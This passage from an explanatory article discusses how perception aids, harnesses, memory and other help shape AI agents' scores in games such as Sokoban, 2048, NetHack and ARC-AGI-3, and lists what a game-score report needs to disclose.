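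Each module took up to 7 days to train, so training all three in turn could take three weeks. The undivided networks trained for up to 5 days with the first-person view and up to 21 days with the overhead view. Karkus and colleagues trained every system until it had nearly stopped improving, so extra training time is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But the split system also had extra guidance during training, because its perception module learned from true maps and its controller earned rewards for each completed move. The experiment therefore shows the combined benefit of splitting the system and the extra guidance that splitting makes possible.

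The team also replaced the ball with a four-legged robot, training a new controller for it but reusing the planner. With the true map, the robot solved 73.7% of hard mazes, compared with 81.8% for the ball.

Sokoban suits this design because a small map contains everything the planner needs. Even so, the planner's five instructions excluded some possible moves. The agent that scored 77.0% wasn't restricted to those instructions, and it discovered that it could free boxes stuck against a wall and push several at once.

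### Language models as players

Developers have also tested general-purpose language models on games. A program called a *harness* passes information about the game to the model and carries out the model's choices. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini played Pokémon in public with harnesses that read facts such as the player's location from the game's memory and added them to the model's input as text.

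Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, describe several levels of help with perception. A harness can draw grid lines and coordinates on the picture, which the model must still read. It can instead give the model the true game state as text, such as "Box at (2,3)", or provide both.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) measured how replacing the picture with the true game state affected scores in ordinary Sokoban and in 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles. Each score is the average of three runs.

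| Model | Sokoban, picture | Sokoban, state as text | 2048, picture | 2048, state as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 5.3 | 97.6 | 117.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 6.0 | 120.5 | 117.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.7 | 114.2 | 115.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 73.3 |
| Random moves | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.4 | 100.4 |

Perception clearly limited o4-mini and Gemini in Sokoban. GPT-4o scored zero even when given the true state, so better vision alone would not have helped it. In 2048, adding a memory of recent moves raised GPT-4o's score to 107.0, a much larger gain than it got from the true state.

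The benchmark's headline scores combine help with perception and help with memory, so they don't show the effect of the perception help alone. OpenAI's o3 went from 106 to 647 in Candy Crush when it received both the game state as text and a memory. In Super Mario Bros, the harness had o3 describe the screen rather than taking the state from the game's data, and these descriptions made less difference.

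BALROG, a 2024 benchmark, compared how well models played games when given text alone and when given text plus images. Its developers found that several models played worse with the images.

### Whether current models still need help

*LiveCraft* (November 2026) is the clearest recent test. It kept the controls the same and changed only what four models received from an open-world game. Adding a text readout of the player's state, such as position, health and inventory, to the screenshots raised every model's score by between 2.3 and 17.4 points. Three of the models improved further when the screenshots were removed.

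By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the four, scored 38.4 with screenshots, 38.6 with text and 55.8 with both. The screenshots evidently gave it useful information that the text left out, but it also gained more from the text than any other model did. Current general-purpose models therefore still benefit from help with perception, and a better model doesn't necessarily benefit less.

Simple messages about what just happened can also help. *AtariBench* (2026) removed the notices that told a model when it had scored or lost a life. In Breakout, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes failed to detect that it had lost a ball, then kept waiting because it never pressed the button for a new one. The notices significantly improved its scores in two of the four games tested.

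Two other benchmarks from November 2026 score screen reading separately. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), a model writes a function that turns screenshots into a list of facts. The score is the share of facts that match the true state within a set tolerance. Like the standard scores for car detectors, this score can count a harmless error and a fatal one equally.

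*Where It Breaks* (2026) had a model transcribe screens from Pac-Man. With extra training for its image-processing part, the model got 401 of 531 items right. With extra training for its language part as well, it got 427. Some apparent perception errors may therefore arise after the image has been processed, and the boundary between perception and decision-making inside such a model is hard to locate.

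A model trained specifically on games may need no help. Lumine 2, an open model released in December 2026, finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* that the average player takes about 27.3 hours. Lumine 2 is built on a fairly small language model (9 billion parameters), but it was trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games.

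GPT-6 Astra relied on other kinds of help to win NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, in September 2026. NetHack draws its world with text characters, so a language model can read the screen directly. According to Kenny's *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), the model wrote its own harness, which added some structure to the text, kept notes in files and automated tedious tasks. The model also had access to the game's source code and won on its third attempt.

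In the same month, Jev, a system that isn't a language model, finished Pokémon Red in under a week. It picked its moves from a list. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Claude Opus 5 coached Jev when it got stuck, so the two systems achieved the result together.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Large differences between its scores are unlikely to be evidence about perception, because the agent receives each frame as exact data and never has to interpret a photograph. ARC Prize's *Game Schema* specifies that a frame is a grid of at most 64 by 64 cells, each holding a whole number from 0 to 15. The agent still has to work out which cells form an object.

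The harness makes a large difference to the score. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, report that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their harness and 30.16% without it. The harness writes the grid out as text, and the model used no screenshots. It also saves the game's history in a file and gives the model tools for searching files and running commands. The developers credit the tools and the way the harness organises the work. They also say that OpenAI's Astra needed a custom harness to reach 99.99%.

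An earlier test with Duke University supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder, a news site, concludes that perception and the data format aren't the bottleneck, and that the hand-made strategies didn't transfer. The high score shows that the model could use the data it received in at least one game.

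It also matters which games a score covers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* lists 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 each, and repeats ARC Prize's warning that developers can tune their systems to the public games.

### What a score has to state

A reader can interpret a game score only if the report answers four questions:

- What did the agent receive? "Text" could mean the true state from the game's memory, a description by another model, or a screen made of characters. The report should also list any quantities that the harness calculated, such as the time until a projectile lands.
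- What was hidden? This covers areas out of sight and details outside the camera view, along with anything the agent received that a human player could not see. If training used hidden facts, the report should say so separately.
- How long did the agent have to act? The answer should include any limit on actions and how the developers counted them, and whether the game paused while the agent was thinking. A language model that takes five seconds to answer makes one decision in the time OpenAI Five made about 37 for each character. *LiveCraft*'s comparison of text and screenshots used a game that waited for the model, so it didn't test whether the models could see quickly enough for real-time play.
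- What else helped? Memory files, search tools, hand-written rules, source code, a second model as coach and earlier practice on the same game can all raise a score without any improvement in perception.

Even complete answers don't show which of these differences caused a gap between two systems. To measure the effect of perception, developers have to run the same agent twice in the same games, changing only its input between runs.
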